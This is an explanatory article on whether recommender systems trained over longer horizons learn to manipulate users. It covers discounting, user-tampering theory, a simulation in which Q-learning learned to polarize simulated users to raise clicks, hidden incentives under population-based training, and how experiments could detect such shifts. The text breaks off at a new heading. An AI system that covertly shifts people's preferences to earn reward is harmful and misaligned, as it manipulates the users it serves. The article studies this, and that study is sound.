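# Long-Horizon Optimization in Deployed Recommender Systems: The Evidence on Manipulation

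## How recommenders are trained, and what counts as manipulation

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses which items, such as videos, posts, songs, news stories or products, to show a person and in what order. Recommenders produce the feeds on Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok and the suggestions on YouTube, Netflix and Spotify, usually without the user typing a query. Most learn from engagement, meaning observed use such as clicks, watch time, comments and shares. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines engagement as behavior that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or a third party. Much of the dispute about recommenders arises because this correlation is imperfect.

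Recommenders were traditionally optimized for a user's next response, such as a click. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) described a growing trend toward optimizing long-term engagement instead. They argued that a system trained this way has an incentive to change its users, since some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice. To judge the claim, a reader needs a rough understanding of how a platform builds a feed and a definition of manipulation that doesn't cover every recommendation.

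### One visit to a feed

Explore is the part of Instagram where people go to find something new, and Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes what happens when someone opens it. Instagram has billions of items and cannot score them all while the user waits. So a first stage, candidate generation (Meta calls it retrieval), pulls out a few thousand that look plausible, for example because they resemble posts the user has liked or saved. A light model then cuts the thousands to about a hundred. A heavier neural network takes those hundred and estimates, for each one, the probability that this user will click on it, like it, or ask to see less of the same. A formula turns the estimates into one score:

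score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ − w₃p₃ + …

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the estimated chances of a click, a like and a request to see less, and each w is a weight the company chooses. The system sorts the items by score, then a final pass demotes possibly harmful posts and breaks up runs of posts by the same author.

The probabilities are forecasts of how a user will react, while the weights are the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth, as Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, a study of X's published code. X's 2023 weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Suppose one post has a 20% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, and another has a 4% chance of a like and a 1.5% chance of a reply. The first scores about 0.17 and the second about 0.22, so the post more likely to get a reply ranks higher. In August 2026 X cut the reply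 weight to 5.0. With the like weight held at 0.5, the scores become 0.125 and 0.095, so the first post now ranks higher even though the predictions about the user have not changed.

Weights can also be negative. According to the notes in X's released code (X, 2026), a predicted block, mute or report lowers a post's score. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified formula in which a share adds 10 points, a comment 3 and a like 1, while probable clickbait subtracts 10. Some platforms also ask a small share of users whether a post was worth their time, then train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. So a ranking score rarely measures engagement alone, and outsiders usually can't see how its parts are weighted. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found 30 ranking weights in the company's 2025 release, all set to zero by default, and the release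 omitted the values used in production.

After the visit, the platform logs what it showed and what the user did, and uses those records to train the next version of the model. The model's recommendations therefore affect the data that later versions are trained on. Meta wrote that it could retrain Explore's ranking networks every hour.

Engineers also run a slower cycle around this one, called the outer loop. They choose a goal metric, search for weights and settings that raise it without hurting other metrics too much, and keep what works. At Meta, a search of this kind on live users sometimes took more than a month. Engineers also put new models through A/B tests, randomized experiments in which some users get the changed system and the rest keep the existing one. Repeatedly selecting models and settings this way can optimize the system for a goal that is not part of any single model's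 training.

### Reward, horizon and discounting

The reward is the number that training tries to make large, such as minutes watched. The horizon is how far into the future the rewards credited to a recommendation reach. A common way to set the horizon is with a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The score of a recommendation is then

reward now + γ × reward at the next step + γ² × reward at the step after that + …

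When γ = 0, every term after the first is zero, so the recommender is myopic, meaning it counts only the immediate response. Here are two invented clips, with reward measured in minutes watched.

| | Minutes now | Extra minutes at each of the next three steps | Score at γ = 0 | Score at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Clip B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 7.9 |

Clip B scores 3 when the recommender is myopic. At γ = 0.9 it scores 3 + 1.8 + 1.62 + 1.46, or about 7.9, and overtakes clip A. The score doesn't depend on why the viewer watched more later, so clip B gets the same credit whether it was the first part of a good series, a lesson that got the viewer into a new hobby, or something that left the viewer uneasy and checking for updates.

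With a discount factor of γ, the effective horizon is about 1/(1−γ) steps. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, explain the formula by imagining a process that continues after each step with probability γ and otherwise stops. It lasts ten steps on average at γ = 0.9 and a hundred at γ = 0.99. A step can last anywhere from a millisecond to half a day or more, depending on the design, so converting a published γ into time requires knowing what the system counts as a step. Ten steps may take five minutes in a feed of short videos, but they take ten days if each step is a day.

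Three training methods differ in how they treat the future. In supervised prediction, a model learns from past records to forecast a user's response, and the platform ranks items by that forecast. *EASformer* (2026), a paper on industrial ranking, still sets up the problem this way. A contextual bandit learns from the results of its own choices, so it can benefit from trying items it is unsure about. But its horizon is one step, and it assumes that showing an item now doesn't affect how the user will be next time. Reinforcement learning (RL) drops that assumption. It trains a system to choose actions that maximize total reward over time, including reward that arrives because an earlier action changed the situation.

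Real users change even when a recommender is trained as a bandit, which assumes that its recommendations don't affect them. Carroll and colleagues cite simulations in which myopic recommenders also pushed users in undesirable directions. Training over a longer horizon gives the recommender credit for the later effects of those pushes. A longer horizon doesn't require reinforcement learning, since a supervised model that predicts whether someone will return next week has a week-long horizon built into its target.

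### Three things companies call "long-term"

When a company says it now optimizes for the long term, it may have lengthened the horizon in the sense just described. The trained system then gets credit for what the same user does later, through a higher γ or a delayed target. We call this longer credit. The theory of manipulation is mainly about this change, because it lets the system earn reward by altering the user.

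A company may instead leave training unchanged and use a long-run metric to choose between models. This is long-run selection, which happens in the outer loop. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with staff from 15 platforms. Its standard case is a ranking change that a platform tests for seven days and then judges by its likely effect on daily active users six months later. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year. Even if each model optimizes only for the next click, a company that repeatedly keeps whichever version brings people back may end up with versions that change people in ways that make them return.

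That pressure may be weaker than the number of tests suggests. The workshop's participants agreed that a change which looks good in the short run rarely turns out bad in the long run, or the reverse. In 200 Netflix tests that Sigerson and colleagues cite, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time, which suggests that the long-run metric changes few decisions. When the two disagree, the long-run metric is sometimes better for users. In one experiment, Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse. People put more effort into rewording their searches, which could look like success in a short-run count of activity, but they gradually came back less often.

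The remaining sense concerns effects through other people, where a platform may credit a recommendation with what somebody else does as a result. Bekavac and Mayer cite an example from S. Messing's analysis of X's 2023 release. A reply counted 27 times as much as a like, but a reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 150 times as much as a like, so the larger credit depended on a second person's behavior. All of this can happen within minutes, so the horizon for any one user stays short, but the system still gains from posts that start conversations or arguments.

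A platform can adopt any one of these without the other two, and evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to the others. For example, picking models by six-month retention doesn't by itself train a system to plan six months ahead.

### What manipulation can mean

Philosophers don't agree on what counts as manipulation between two people, let alone between a person and a recommender. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) sorts the existing definitions by four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. These features could help determine whether a video app manipulated a man who first opened it to watch football highlights and half a year later mostly watches betting tips.

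An incentive exists if moving a user toward betting tips would have raised the system's reward during training. One way to check is to draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's choices, through the user's tastes, to the reward. A long horizon makes such paths easier to find, since no single recommendation can get someone hooked. Even when an incentive exists, the system may not act on it if it had too little data to find the strategy or too little influence over the user for the strategy to be worthwhile.

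Intent is meant to close that gap. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when one can understand it as planning around how its behavior affects its objective. They add that this does not imply that the system has a mind. This criterion should separate a reliable pattern from an accident, such as a run of betting clips shown while the system was trying items at random. One proposed test is whether the system would change its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. Running that test usually takes access that outsiders lack, and nobody has settled what would count as passing. User tampering is a learned policy of changing users because changed users yield more reward later. It combines incentive with something close to intent, and it may or may not have the other two features.

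Covertness is the degree to which a user is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues call the influence persuasion if the user knows about it and agrees, and coercion if the user knows and doesn't agree. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* also treats hidden influence as central, and adds that it works by exploiting weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. But almost every recommender is covert to some extent, because hardly anyone, including engineers, understands how a feed works.

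A recommender harms a user if it leaves them worse off than they would have been otherwise. The answer depends on whether the comparison is with a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's app or no app at all. Some definitions of manipulation don't require harm, because a hidden influence can help people. For example, changing the default on an organ donation form signs up many more donors, mostly through inertia.

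*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) applies a different definition, the "indifference" view, on which influence is manipulative if it aims to work and the method wasn't chosen to show the person reasons. A feed that ranks by predicted clicks would seem to qualify whatever its horizon. The definition therefore can't help anyone find out whether a longer horizon made manipulation worse, though the moral complaint may be fair. A few authors count all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a program that orders math exercises to improve learning would then count as manipulative, even though it would be useless without this influence.

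A workable definition of manipulation for judging deployed systems is influence that the system has an incentive to exert, that works covertly, and that the user would not endorse. The user's judgment replaces harm as a criterion. The definition leaves out intent because outsiders can rarely establish it, so some accidental influence will count as manipulation.

### Why engagement cannot show it

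Manipulation on this definition is narrower than preference shift, which is any change the recommendations cause in what a user likes, wants or believes. Neither is visible in engagement figures. A doubling of the man's viewing over the half year could mean that the system got better at finding what he already liked, that he changed for reasons outside the app, such as friends who bet, or that the feed changed him. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still look successful by the usual metrics, as long as the user stayed engaged.

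Their partial remedy is to estimate how his tastes would have shifted "naturally", under a recommender that chose at random, and to flag large departures from that estimate. This helps identify whether the recommender caused a change, but it can't show whether the change was bad, and many are good. If the man had drifted from football to chess and been delighted, the records would look the same, including the feed's role in the change. Brown argues that recommendations can help people understand themselves by prompting them to ask whether a suggestion fits, much as a friend's remark might, though a feed that doesn't explain its choices can also mislead them about who they are.

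Unlike the reluctant gambler, the chess player wants to have the taste he now has. Philosophers call this a second-order desire, and *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) uses such desires to distinguish manipulation from changes the user wants, whether or not the recommender caused them. Clicks are poor evidence of these desires, since people click on plenty they wish they didn't, so someone has to ask them. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The two answers can conflict because the feed helped shape the person who approves afterwards, and philosophers still argue over which answer should count.

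## What theory predicts when the horizon lengthens

Theory is clearer about when a recommender gains from changing a user than about whether the change is bad. The basic prediction can be derived in a few lines of arithmetic. Since 2020, researchers have mostly studied whether a learning system would find the strategy that produces this gain, and when the prediction fails.

### A toy case

Take a recommender that earns one point per click. Its user clicks on items she likes 40% of the time. It could also show her provoking items, say angry posts from people she disagrees with, which she clicks only 10% of the time. But suppose five of these in a row leave her so worked up that from then on she clicks on items she likes 70% of the time. (All these numbers are invented.)

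Over H steps, showing her liked items throughout earns 0.4H clicks on average. Provoking her first earns

0.1 × 5 + 0.7 × (H − 5) = 0.7H − 3

The two totals are equal at H = 10. A recommender that counts clicks over eight steps gets fewer by provoking her (2.6 rather than 3.2), while one that counts clicks over twenty steps gets more (11 rather than 8).

A discount factor produces the same kind of threshold. If the sequence runs on indefinitely, liked items score 0.4/(1−γ), while provoking her first scores (0.1(1−γ⁵) + 0.7γ⁵)/(1−γ). Provoking wins when

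0.1 + 0.6γ⁵ > 0.4, or γ⁵ > ½

That means γ above about 0.87, which corresponds to an effective horizon of just under eight steps. A myopic recommender compares 0.1 with 0.4 and shows her what she already likes.

Five posts is a very short time to change what somebody likes. If the change takes k steps and the click rates stay as they are, provoking is the better strategy when γᵏ > ½. Suppose the change takes three weeks and the user sees 50 items a day. Then k is 1,050, and γ has to exceed about 0.9993, which means an effective horizon of about 1,500 items, or 30 days. Treating each day as one step lowers the threshold for γ to 0.968, but the horizon is still about a month. A recommender with γ = 0.99 per item has an effective horizon of only 100 items, or two days of use. At that discount rate, a click three weeks away is worth about 0.003% of a click now, and no plausible rise in click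 rates could make up for that. Knowing that a platform uses reinforcement learning is therefore of little use without knowing the horizon in days and having some estimate of how long the shift takes.

Even with a long enough horizon, the system has to find the strategy during training. If a tenth of all items are provoking, five random picks in a row will all be provoking about once in 100,000 tries. The search is much easier if each provoking item moves the user a little, because the system can then learn the strategy one item at a time. Users may also quit. If more than about 43% of them leave for good during the provoking stage, the strategy loses at every horizon, because the remaining 57% clicking at a rate of 0.7 produce no more clicks than everyone clicking at 0.4.

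### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) generalized this logic in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They drew the recommender's situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from the system's decisions, through whatever those decisions affect, to its rewards. The system has only a record of what it has shown and what the user clicked. In their example, two students have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics next. The diagram therefore needs another variable for the user's hidden opinions and interests. Since reading can change people's interests, it also needs an arrow from the recommendations to that variable.

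Recommendations can now lead to reward in two ways:

recommendation → click → reward

recommendation → hidden interests → later clicks → reward

Designers intend the system to take the direct route to reward. The route through users' hidden interests gives it what Kasirzadeh and Evans, following earlier work on causal diagrams, call an instrumental control incentive. If shifting those interests in some direction would raise the expected reward, the system also has an instrumental goal to shift them that way. When γ = 0, the longer route creates neither the incentive nor the goal, because its reward arrives too late to count.

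Kasirzadeh and Evans then give two definitions related to user tampering. Tampering is *learnable* if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden interests at some point. A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations could not change anybody's interests. In the toy case, tampering is learnable once γ passes 0.87, and the recommender exploits it if training actually leads it to show the five provoking items.

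Learnable tampering is easy to establish but proves little, because people do change and almost any recommender with a long enough horizon will meet the definition. It is more useful to test whether a system exploits tampering. Testing this directly requires a comparison with a world in which feeds don't change people, which is possible only in simulation. Studies of real users need a substitute, such as the method Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 for estimating, before deployment, how a recommender would shift users' preferences.

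The problem is also hard to fix through engineering. Researchers had already studied reward tampering, in which a system alters the formula that scores it. Here the formula stays at one point per click, but the system changes the user. One proposed remedy is to model the user's initial tastes and reward the system for what a user with those tastes would have clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone who became interested in politics on their own would then keep getting a feed based on their earlier tastes.

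### A simulated recommender that polarized its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed to test whether a standard algorithm would exploit tampering. The feed makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. There are five types of user. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. The "moderate left" user starts at 30% for left-wing, 25% for centrist and 10% for right-wing articles. Two right-wing types mirror these, and a centrist type prefers the centrist source.

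The simulation also included a polarizing effect. Each time a left-wing user gets a right-wing article, her chance of clicking left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than one, and the reverse happens for right-wing users. A 75% cap on click rates kept users from clicking on everything. The discount factor was 0.999, which hardly discounts rewards over 30 steps.

They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each choice in each situation. They used the simple version because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas deep Q-learning, which large systems need, might have settled on a harmless policy by luck.

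The trained system worked in three stages with left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed what type of user it was serving. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it returned to left-wing articles, which the users now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same three stages on user types that were absent from its training. The simulation gave it no way to polarize centrists, so it showed them what they already liked.

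This is the strategy from the toy example, and the algorithm found it without being told to polarize people. However, the researchers built the polarizing effect into their model, which they describe as greatly simplified. They based the effect on research showing that a high volume of opposing political content can increase polarization. That research does not show that a few articles from one side will make someone click more often on articles from the other. If each opposing article raised the click rate by 10%, for example, seven would take a strong-left user from 40% to the cap. If the same change took three weeks on a real platform, the algorithm would need the month-long horizon worked out above, as well as training data that linked the start of the month to the end.

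In the same simulation, Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their system with a simple baseline that recommended at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best. The baseline earned a similar total reward. They find this worrying because training kept converging on the tampering policy even though a safer one earned about as much. But it also means that tampering gained little, and a small gain is easy to miss in noisy data from real users. About a third of the random recommendations also came from the opposing side and polarized some users by accident, so the baseline isn't a clean comparison.

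The simulation shows that Q-learning will learn to change users if there is a way to do so that works within a session and increases its reward, but it can't show that such a way exists with real users. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis that built on this work, deliberately rewarded simulated recommenders for shifting political beliefs. Sparr wrote, however, that the thesis was not meant to prove that such tampering happens now or that current systems could do it.

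### How a myopic system can regain the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that the apparently simple fix of setting γ to zero can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift is their name for a change in a system's inputs that the system itself caused. In a news recommender, some readers might leave the service, or those who stay might come to like different things. Either change can make clicks easier to predict, so the system's accuracy may rise even though it has become no better at predicting what the original readers wanted.

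Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present when some behavior would improve performance, and hidden when the learner wouldn't pick up that behavior however long it trained. Myopia hides the incentive to change users without removing it, and a change in the training setup can reveal it.

They tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its own past. In each round it cooperates or defects. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating makes the next round worth a full point more. A learner that always defects averages −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates averages zero. With γ = 0 a learner should defect, and learners trained in the ordinary way almost always did.

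The experiment then added an outer loop called population-based training. Many learners train side by side, and at regular intervals the procedure overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners in large populations now often cooperated, although the reward and the discount factor had not changed. Those that happened to cooperate were earning higher rewards by the time the procedure compared them, so it kept and copied them.

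Cooperation appeared even when the procedure compared learners after every round, which leaves no time for cooperating to raise later rewards. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it tends to be compared in a round when its reward is high. The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. In three of five runs, plain Q-learning with γ = 0 kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Setting γ to 0 is therefore weaker evidence of myopic behavior than it seems.

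Their last experiment was a toy news recommender. Showing readers a topic always raised their interest in it, and how much they used the service depended on how well the top story suited them. Population-based training, with 20 recommenders compared every ten steps, made predictions accurate sooner. It also changed readers' interests faster and further, and the mix of readers using the service changed faster. As in the political simulation, drift was built into the setup, so the experiment shows only that selection increased it, and only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, population-based training was associated with less drift, perhaps because weak predictors can't exploit it.

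A company that keeps whichever version of its feed does best in A/B tests is running a similar but slower outer loop. Population-based training directly copies the winners' learned parameters many times in a run, whereas a platform compares versions over days or weeks. A test can favor a version for changing its users only if the change improves the measured results before the test ends. A seven-day test can't directly reward a change that takes three weeks, but it might do so indirectly if staff judge the result by a forecast of later use that reflects early signs of the change.

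Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping. They moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner got the benefit of its actions. This mostly worked in the simple tests but failed in the news recommender.

Ordinary retraining can also lead to long-horizon behavior. A platform might train a model to predict how long a user's whole session will last if the next item is a given video, then always show the video with the highest prediction. The model makes one choice at a time and does no planning. But the session lengths in its training data depend on what the platform recommended later in each session, so each round of retraining takes account of the system's own future behavior. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, proved that with accurate enough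 predictions this cycle ends up at the same policy as reinforcement learning. They conclude that the effective horizon of such a system is the longest one in the metrics it predicts. They also say that real predictions are often poor, that users and content keep changing, and that platforms filter and re-rank the results. Nobody has measured how much these factors weaken the effect.

Ignoring changes in users' tastes doesn't make a recommender safe either. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), by Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, several of whom work at Meta, models a platform that never recommends harmful items, though its users can find them elsewhere. If tastes are fixed, the best policy is to show the items users are most likely to click, however heavily the platform penalizes harm, because every click on the platform keeps the user away from the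 harmful items. If tastes drift toward whatever people choose, this no longer holds, because an item that gets a click today can bring the user's tastes closer to the harmful ones. In experiments that started from real movie ratings, policies that accounted for the drift did up to 77% better than the alternatives at balancing clicks against harm.

### Why a longer horizon can also help

Earlier papers disagreed about whether a longer horizon increases or reduces a system's incentives to influence people. Some recommended keeping systems myopic to avoid these incentives, while others found them even at a horizon of a single step or suggested that a longer horizon would remove some of them. Carroll and colleagues argue that these positions can all be right, because the horizon affects the incentives in several ways at once.

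A longer horizon lets a system learn more strategies, since it can't learn a ten-step plan if its training counts only five steps. It also gives slow strategies time to make up for the reward they lose early on, as in the toy case. The paper proves a general version of this for simple settings in which a user can change once and never change back. If the changed user brings in more reward per step in the long run than the system could get without changing her, then every optimal policy changes her when the horizon is long enough. The theorem doesn't specify how long that is, and most of the dispute about real platforms is over this question.

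But a longer horizon also lets a recommender account for delayed harms. Clickbait gets a click now but makes the user trust the feed less afterwards. A myopic recommender counts the click but not the lost trust, so it treats clickbait as a success.

The toy case can show both effects if we add a misleading headline that the user clicks 60% of the time. Afterwards she is annoyed and clicks the next item only 10% of the time, whatever it is, before going back to normal. Compared with an item she likes, the headline gains 0.2 clicks now and loses 0.3 at the next step, so showing it is worthwhile only when 0.3γ is less than 0.2, or γ is below 0.67. Provoking her is still worthwhile only when γ is above 0.87.

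| Discount factor | Effective horizon | What earns most |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | Under 3 steps | Clickbait |
| 0.67 to 0.87 | 3 to about 8 steps | Items she already likes |
| Above 0.87 | More than about 8 steps | Provoking her first |

Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.8 makes this recommender better for her, and raising it again to 0.95 makes it worse. Carroll and colleagues describe the same pattern with clickbait and addiction. In their hypothetical case, an engineer lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait, and the system can then learn to form a habit in the user, which earns even more reward. They report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They say it is an open question whether real systems go on to find the addictive strategy.

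The relation between horizon and influence can be more complicated than a single dip. In one of the paper's worked examples, leaving the user alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing her loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on as the effect wears off, until the points per step turn negative. Influence earns more in total only if the system counts between 6 and 15 steps. At 15 steps it earns 19 points against 15, but at 16 steps it earns 15 against 16. The paper describes many such reversals as unlikely in real cases. But a test at one horizon may be a poor guide to the next longer one, especially when several kinds of influence are possible and each has its own thresholds.

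This mathematics does not distinguish good influence from bad. In another of their examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, a change he would hate beforehand and approve of afterwards. A system that maximizes his ratings as they come in will do this if its horizon is longer than two steps. They then give an example with the same mathematical structure in which an AI personal trainer nudges a tired person into becoming energetic, and many readers will feel differently about that. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on this framework, argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so designers should try to govern it rather than aim for neutrality.

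### Users who notice

Most of these models assume that the user reacts to each item but never to how she is changing. Some newer models drop that assumption. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) simulates a user whose natural opinion is −1 while the platform keeps recommending content at +1. If she clicks at a steady rate, her opinion drifts as far as the model allows. If she clicks less whenever she notices the drift, her opinion returns to where it began, but she ends up getting nothing from the platform. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the model to people who also influence one another and finds the same trade-off, in which users can prevent drift in the long run only by consuming less.

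If people behave like this, a longer horizon should make noticeable drift less attractive to a recommender, because the lost clicks eventually reduce its reward. Influence that people don't notice would carry no such penalty. A farsighted system would then do best by influencing users who aren't paying attention, or by changing users slowly, which is close to what "covert" means in definitions of manipulation. But these papers assume that people react this way. Surveys and experiments would be needed to find out how many people monitor their own opinions while scrolling.

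### Predictions to check on a real platform

Most of these predictions compare two versions of a recommender that have the same reward and similar users but different horizons.

1. A longer horizon increases preference shift only if it is at least roughly as long as the shift takes. Going from two minutes to ten should do nothing to tastes that take weeks to change.
2. The longer-horizon version gives up some engagement early, by showing people items they are unlikely to click, and earns it back later from the same people.
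3. The early sacrifice is largest for users whose tastes are easy to move. It is close to zero for users who don't respond, and for those who cut back when they notice a change.
4. Users move toward whatever tastes earn the most reward, so a change in the reward, such as from clicks to minutes watched, can change the direction of the shift.
5. Clickbait falls as the horizon lengthens, even where habitual use rises.
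6. If the models themselves stay myopic, users still drift more when the company chooses between models with longer tests or longer-run metrics.

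## What evidence would show that a longer horizon caused manipulation

To find out whether a longer horizon changes people, a platform could randomly assign users to a recommender with a short or a long horizon, keep everything else the same, and compare the two groups some months later. Most real evidence falls well short of this experiment, but it is a useful standard for seeing what weaker studies leave out.

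### The ideal test

Both recommenders would need the same reward, the same stock of items and the same rules against harmful posts. Suppose the reward is minutes watched and each step is a day. One version could use γ = 0 and the other γ = 0.97, an effective horizon of about 33 days. Each should learn only from its own users. If the platform trained both on pooled records, the γ = 0 version would learn partly from users whom the other version had already changed. Engineers would also have to stop tuning either version on long-run metrics during the test, because that tuning could restore the incentive that γ = 0 is supposed to remove.

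The test has to last longer than the change researchers are looking for. If a shift in taste takes three weeks, the long-horizon system can't learn that the shift increases its reward until it has more than three weeks of data on some users. It then needs time to use what it learned on other users. Two weeks would therefore be too short, though six months would probably be enough.

Researchers also have to measure preferences outside the feed, because someone whose feed is full of betting tips will click on some of them, whatever he thinks of betting. Researchers could email both groups the same survey, or offer everyone the same twenty videos and see which ones people pick. They should also do this before the test, and ask people then how they would like their tastes and habits to change.

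A difference between the groups would show that the horizon mattered, but not which version had changed its users. The myopic version might have changed its users for the worse with clickbait, while the long-horizon version had little effect on its own. A third group with a random or chronological feed would help show which version was responsible.

A preference shift alone is not manipulation, so researchers would also have to check the other criteria. They could test for the incentive by checking whether users whose preferences shifted went on to produce more reward. They could test for covertness by asking users what they thought the feed was doing. The answers users gave before the test would help show whether they endorse the result.

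### Weaker designs

The table ranks designs by how much they can reveal about the horizon in particular.

| Grade | Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomized horizon, preferences measured outside the feed | Whether the horizon changed people | Little, if the test is long and large enough |
| 2 | Randomized horizon, engagement only | Whether the horizon changed how people use the app | Whether the people changed, or the system served them better |
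| 3 | Randomized change of objective | Whether ranking affects people | Whether the horizon had anything to do with it |
| 4 | Before-and-after comparison | Whether something changed around the launch | What caused it |
| 5 | Audit with no comparison | What the feed showed | Whether it changed anyone |

A company's A/B test of a longer-horizon algorithm is normally grade 2. With little extra effort, the platform could make it more informative by showing both groups the same fixed set of items for a week after the test ends. If people from the long-horizon group still click differently, then the people themselves differ. The items have to be identical for everyone because a personalized feed would keep treating the groups differently based on their histories.

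A grade 3 experiment might replace predicted clicks with survey ratings, or a ranked feed with a chronological one. Even if it measures beliefs carefully, it may reveal little about the horizon's effect, because the two feeds differ in many other ways. It may well be better evidence than a grade 2 test on the broader question of whether feeds change beliefs. It also bears indirectly on the theory, because if drastic changes in ranking barely affect people, a change in γ alone is less likely to, at least over the same period.

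Before-and-after comparisons improve when a change reaches some countries or user groups earlier than others, because those still waiting can serve as a rough control group. Audits usually record what a platform recommends to researchers' fake accounts. An audit might find that the feed shifts from football to betting within an hour. But a fake account has no tastes, so the audit can't show whether the recommendations change what users like. It also can't show whether the horizon made a difference unless there is a matching audit of a shorter-horizon system.

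None of these designs is evidence about the horizon unless the horizon really lengthened, which a company's talk of "long-term value" doesn't establish.

### How many users it takes

Small shifts require very large surveys. Let d be the difference between two groups' average answers, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for how much people's answers vary. With the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), the number of users needed in each group, or arm, is

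n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Halving the shift therefore quadruples the sample size needed. The last column of the table shows what each shift would mean for a yes-or-no question on which users start out evenly split.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Users per arm | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 1,600 | 50% → 55% |
| 0.05 | about 6,300 | 50% → 52.5% |
| 0.02 | about 39,000 | 50% → 51% |
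| 0.01 | about 157,000 | 50% → 50.5% |

On a platform with a billion users, a shift of 0.02 would mean ten million people changing their answer. Published experiments are too small to detect a shift of that size reliably. The experiments that academics ran with Meta around the 2020 US election were unusually large, and each surveyed about 23,000 Facebook users. A sample of that size, split evenly, is enough to detect a shift of about 0.037, so a null result would still be compatible with a shift of 0.02.

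Asking everyone the same questions beforehand can reduce the sample needed. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the required sample by about half, from 39,000 to 20,000 per arm. But if half the participants skip the final survey, researchers would need to recruit 40,000 per arm.

Researchers may detect an effect more easily by studying people whose tastes are easy to change, since theory predicts the largest effects on them. Suppose a tenth of users shift by 0.2 standard deviations and the rest don't shift at all. The average shift is only 0.02, but a study confined to the susceptible tenth would need only about 390 of them per arm. Researchers would have to identify these people before the test, because anyone who searches enough subgroups afterwards will find an apparent effect by chance.

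### What else could explain a change

Platforms rarely change one thing at a time. A company that runs 10,000 experiments a year starts about 27 a day, so a comparison of one month with the next also reflects hundreds of other changes, along with elections, school holidays and rival apps' launches. Randomization removes most of this confounding because the treatment and control groups are exposed to the same changes and events.

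An A/B test on 1% of users gives video creators little reason to change what they produce. After a full launch, they learn what the new ranking rewards and make more of it. The test can therefore miss a large part of the eventual effect, while a before-and-after comparison mixes the creators' response with the recommender's own effect.

Users also select their own content, so the feed may only be following a user's clicks as his interest shifts from football to betting tips. Even if the betting tips appeared in his feed before he showed any interest in them, the system may have predicted the change from the records of similar users without causing it.

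Then there is interference, which occurs when one group's treatment affects the other. Users with the long-horizon feed share posts with friends who have the short-horizon one, or argue with them over dinner. This usually makes the two groups more alike and the measured effect too small. Researchers can randomize whole towns or clusters of friends, but people in a cluster resemble one another, so each additional person adds less information. With m people per cluster and a correlation of ρ between their answers, the required sample grows by a factor of

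1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 1,000 people per cluster and a correlation of just 0.01, the factor is about 11, and 39,000 users per arm become roughly 430,000.

If the long-horizon version keeps casual users who would quit the other version, the remaining users in the two groups will differ even if nobody's tastes changed. Researchers therefore need to compare everyone originally assigned to each group, including those who quit, which requires measurements taken outside the app.

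### Estimating the shift from logs

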